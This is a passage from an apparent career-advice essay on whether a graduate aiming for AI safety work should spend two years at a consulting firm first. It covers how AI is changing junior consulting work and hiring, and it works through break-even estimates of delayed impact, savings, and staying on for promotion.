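The big strategy firms say they are still hiring. Bain's head of consultant recruiting told Lem (2026, *The MBB Aren’t Hiring Fewer MBAs*) that the firm's next class of MBA interns would be its second largest ever, and McKinsey said it had raised its targets for interns and full-time hires. City AM's *BCG, Bain and Alvarez to ramp up entry level hiring* reports that Bain's UK office planned to hire 25% more graduates than the year before. BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, told The Wall Street Journal that BCG hadn't reduced its junior intake.

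The picture at the accounting firms is more mixed. PwC's US chief says it is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). PwC in the UK cut its graduate intake from about 1,500 to 1,300 but blamed the economy more than AI (SightsIn Plus, 2026, *PwC to Boost Graduate Recruitment After Recent Hiring Slowdown*). By October its chief executive expected the hiring of young people across the sector to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). But in 2025, two executives at Big Four firms had expected graduate recruitment at the UK's largest consulting and accounting firms to fall by about half in the coming year (The Irish Times, 2025, *Top consultancies freeze starting salaries as AI threatens pyramid model*).

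Recruiters have a reason to sound confident, since good students may avoid a firm that seems to be shrinking, and neither Bain nor McKinsey publishes exact numbers. *AI Is Upending How Consulting Firms Hire Talent* (Tarki and Raczynski, 2026) says that AI has led professional services firms to cut junior hiring sharply, but that category is much wider than the three strategy firms. Bloomberg's *McKinsey, Bain Rush to Hire College Interns Before Big Banks Do* (2026) says that McKinsey and Bain started recruiting student interns earlier in 2026 than in past years, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had stopped wanting juniors.

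London Business School's careers director told Lem that consulting recruiters used to want generalists but now prefer MBA students with expertise from an earlier job. Bain has also been hiring more people from industry each year. Someone who turns down Bain to work on AI policy might be able to apply again later as a specialist, but they couldn't count on an offer. BCG, for example, received 1.7 million applications last year and accepted fewer than 1% of them.

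### What a junior still learns

McKinsey's AI saved 1.5 million hours of searching and summarising in one year and made 2.5 million charts in six months, according to IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future*. Juniors used to do most of this work. McKinsey has about 40,000 employees, so the time saved averages roughly 38 hours each, or about a week's work per year. Junior analysts presumably saved much more than the average. The figures are from January 2026, so they are probably out of date.

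The change at KPMG seems to be larger. *KPMG rebuilds early careers training* reports that AI now does the routine analysis and checking that used to take six of a junior's eight hours. The article argues that juniors learned judgement almost by accident, for example by building the same model for 40 clients. PwC UK has kept some routine work for its juniors so that they learn to notice where accounts that might look "black and white" to a machine depend on someone's opinion, as its chief people officer explained in The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). BCG has warned that heavy use of AI can weaken judgement and problem framing unless employers build in practice, according to IADS's *Why some junior employees work well with AI—and others don’t*.

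A graduate who joins Bain in 2027 may therefore produce better slides than DeWahl did there and understand them less well.

AI has done less to replace persuasion. McKinsey is trying out an interview that imitates a meeting with a senior client. Candidates have to build rapport and gently push back when the client asks for extra work, though the interview doesn't count towards the result yet. A chief of staff needs the same skill when colleagues hand them stray projects. Bain's UK head, Clare Gordon, says juniors need to work alongside experts to learn how to drive change through an organisation, which is the part of the job that Armstrong thinks only humans can do.

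It's less clear how much of this a junior consultant gets to practise. Namaan Mian of Management Consulted told The Irish Times that firms now do less traditional strategy work and more work helping companies adopt AI, and that it is harder to put a 23-year-old on those AI projects.

Those who do get onto them might be better prepared for a nonprofit than earlier consultants were. On three-quarters of BCG's largest AI projects, part of the fee now depends on results, such as lower costs for the client. A team paid this way has a reason to stay interested after the final presentation, and it finds out whether the plan worked. But Schweizer puts the share of such contracts in the rest of BCG's work at well under a third.

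### Can a small organisation get the same skills from AI?

The best evidence on this comes from KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026), a study with the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers first had AI agents do tasks that closely resembled client work. Then 523 early-career KPMG employees did tasks in their own areas using the same AI. About 50% did better than the AI alone, 26% did about as well, and 24% did worse.

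Roughly half of these employees added nothing to the AI's work or made it worse. The people who did worse than the AI had foundational skills as good as those of the people who beat it, but they often chased irrelevant points when criticising its output. Those who beat it framed the problem for the AI, used their knowledge of the field and improved the result over several rounds.

KPMG sells advice on using AI, and the employees weren't strategy consultants. The summary also doesn't give the size of the differences, so the half who beat the AI may have done so by a little or a lot. Still, the study suggests that a nonprofit could get a competent first draft of many analyses without hiring an analyst.

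For the nonprofit that wanted to double its staff, an AI could probably draw the hiring tree and work out the 55 offers and 220 finalists in a minute or two. It could also suggest that senior staff might not have time for the interviews. But someone would still have to notice that one of the five people who can judge candidates is about to resign, and persuade the other four to train more assessors.

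AI that can do analysis doesn't always make analysts less valuable. Todd, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the example of radiologists. AI is good at reading scans, but radiologists spend only about a third of their time on that, and there are now more of them than before. The effect depends heavily on the share of working time that AI takes over. If AI took over all of that third, a radiologist could handle 50% more patients, but if it took over six of a junior consultant's eight hours, the junior could do four times as much, and a firm would need four times as much work to keep the same number of juniors busy.

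A small nonprofit is unlikely to have four times as much analysis to do, so the skills of someone who spent two years on models and slides have probably lost more value there than the skills of an engagement manager, who spends more time with people. Todd still thinks a student who could get a consulting job should look for white-collar work, but in the parts that involve social skills, management or messy problems. By that standard, a consulting job is worth more if the graduate will work with clients from the first year, and they should ask about this before accepting.

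### A break-even over ten years

Suppose a graduate can start at an AI safety organisation now or after two years in consulting, and cares only about how much useful work they do there in the next ten years. Consulting first leaves eight years instead of ten, so they would have to do 25% more useful work per year to make up the difference (10 ÷ 8 = 1.25).

Work may also be worth less the later it is done. If its value falls by 15% each year, the first year counts as 1, the second as 0.85, the third as about 0.72, and so on. All ten years add up to 5.35 and the last eight to 3.50, so the former consultant, who works only the last eight, would have to be about 53% more productive to match someone who works all ten.

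That is a bit unfair to consulting, because beginners are rarely much use. If the direct worker's first two years count as half, the required advantage falls to about 13% ignoring the harm from delay and 26% including it. But this assumes that the former consultant is fully useful from the first day, which is doubtful for someone who doesn't know the field, so the last row of the table counts their first year there as half too.

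| Assumption | Delay costs nothing | Work loses 15% of its value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts in full | 25% | 53% |
| The direct worker's first two years count half | 13% | 26% |
| The former consultant's first year in the field counts half as well | 20% | 41% |

An advantage of 13% seems quite achievable for someone who has learned to run a project and write clearly. An advantage of 53% is a lot to expect from two years as an analyst, especially if AI does much of the analysis. Whether outsiders need weeks or years to learn the context also matters, since one slow year raises the 26% figure to 41%.

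The 15% is only an illustration, and people who expect very fast progress would choose a higher number. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If work became worthless once that happened, its expected value would fall by about 30% a year. The former consultant would then have to be about 55% better than the direct worker, even if the direct worker's first two years counted half.

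But work wouldn't necessarily become worthless. Governments would still have to decide what to do about very powerful companies, for instance, and might need more help than before. Todd also thinks not everyone should plan for the shortest timeline. A new graduate has less influence now than a senior official, and so has a better reason to spend time preparing.

Early recruiting makes the delay longer than two years for some students. Bloomberg reports that McKinsey began its search for summer 2027 interns in the spring of 2026 instead of June. A student who got one of these internships would typically graduate in 2028 and finish two years at the firm in 2030, about four years after choosing consulting. McKinsey has a similar problem because it hires people 12 to 18 months before they start, and one of its partners told Lem that the firm doesn't know what the world will look like by then.

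### What the sum leaves out

After two years at a governance institute, the direct worker may have learned which officials to call and which arguments persuade them, and may keep improving faster than the former consultant. The 25% is the former consultant's advantage over someone with that experience, not over a new graduate.

Savings are one reason to take a consulting job. New graduates at the three strategy firms earned $135,000–140,000 in their first year in 2024 and 2025, including bonuses. Someone who saved $25,000 a year would have $50,000 after two years, which could pay for six months of job hunting or make a low nonprofit salary easier to accept.

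People who take a consulting job as preparation may also never leave. Simon van Teutem, who turned down McKinsey and Morgan Stanley, interviewed 212 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers for a book. He told Roytburg (2025), in *The Bermuda Triangle of Talent*, that most people believe they can leave the corporate world after two or three years but very few do. One lawyer planned to stay only until he had saved a certain sum, but he kept raising it as he bought and renovated a flat, and he was still at the same firm in his mid-forties.

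This can be consistent with estimates that most consultants leave long before partnership, because someone who moves from Bain to a private equity fund has left consulting but not the corporate world. If one in five graduates who plan to move to AI safety never does, the 13% in the table rises to about 41%, because the other four have to make up for the fifth. Some people who start in AI safety also leave it, which would lower that figure.

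The most important omission is probably whether the graduate can get a direct job at all. If finding one takes a year, and their first two years in it count as half, they do the equivalent of eight full years of work in ten. The former consultant also does eight, so needs no advantage to match them, or only about 2% if each year of delay makes work 15% less valuable. The former consultant might also have to search for a year, but could do some of it while earning a salary.

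Todd says people can move into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. Some people surely do, but this seems optimistic as a general rule, given that Cameron needed 17 months and Chapman about two years. A graduate with both a consulting offer and a direct job offer should usually take the direct job if it comes with a good manager. Accepting the consulting offer is much more reasonable for a graduate whose only alternative is a job search of unknown length.

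### Staying for promotion

After two years, the same consultant has eight of the ten years left. If promotion to manager is a year away, waiting for it leaves seven, so the promotion has to make them 14% more productive to make up for the lost time, or 26% if work loses 15% of its value with each year of delay. If promotion is three years away, as McKinsey's five-year minimum for engagement managers roughly implies, it has to make them 60% more productive, or 113% with the same yearly loss.

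The promotion isn't certain either. If the consultant has a 50% chance of getting it within the year, and the extra year is useless without it, they would have to gain about 29% from the promotion, or 52% counting the loss from delay.

Even so, the extra year could be worth more than the first two. Running a team is the experience that most analysts lack, that many employers ask for in their job ads, and that AI seems least likely to devalue. Someone a few months from leading their first team probably has a good reason to stay and lead it. If that is still three years away, they could instead spend the time running operations at a nonprofit with five employees, where they would learn to manage people and pick up the context at the same time.

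A consultant who is unsure whether to stay for a promotion could start applying before the firm decides on it, since hiring at these organisations can take up to eight months. Staying may help if employers want someone who has managed a team, but not if they say the candidate needs to understand the field better.
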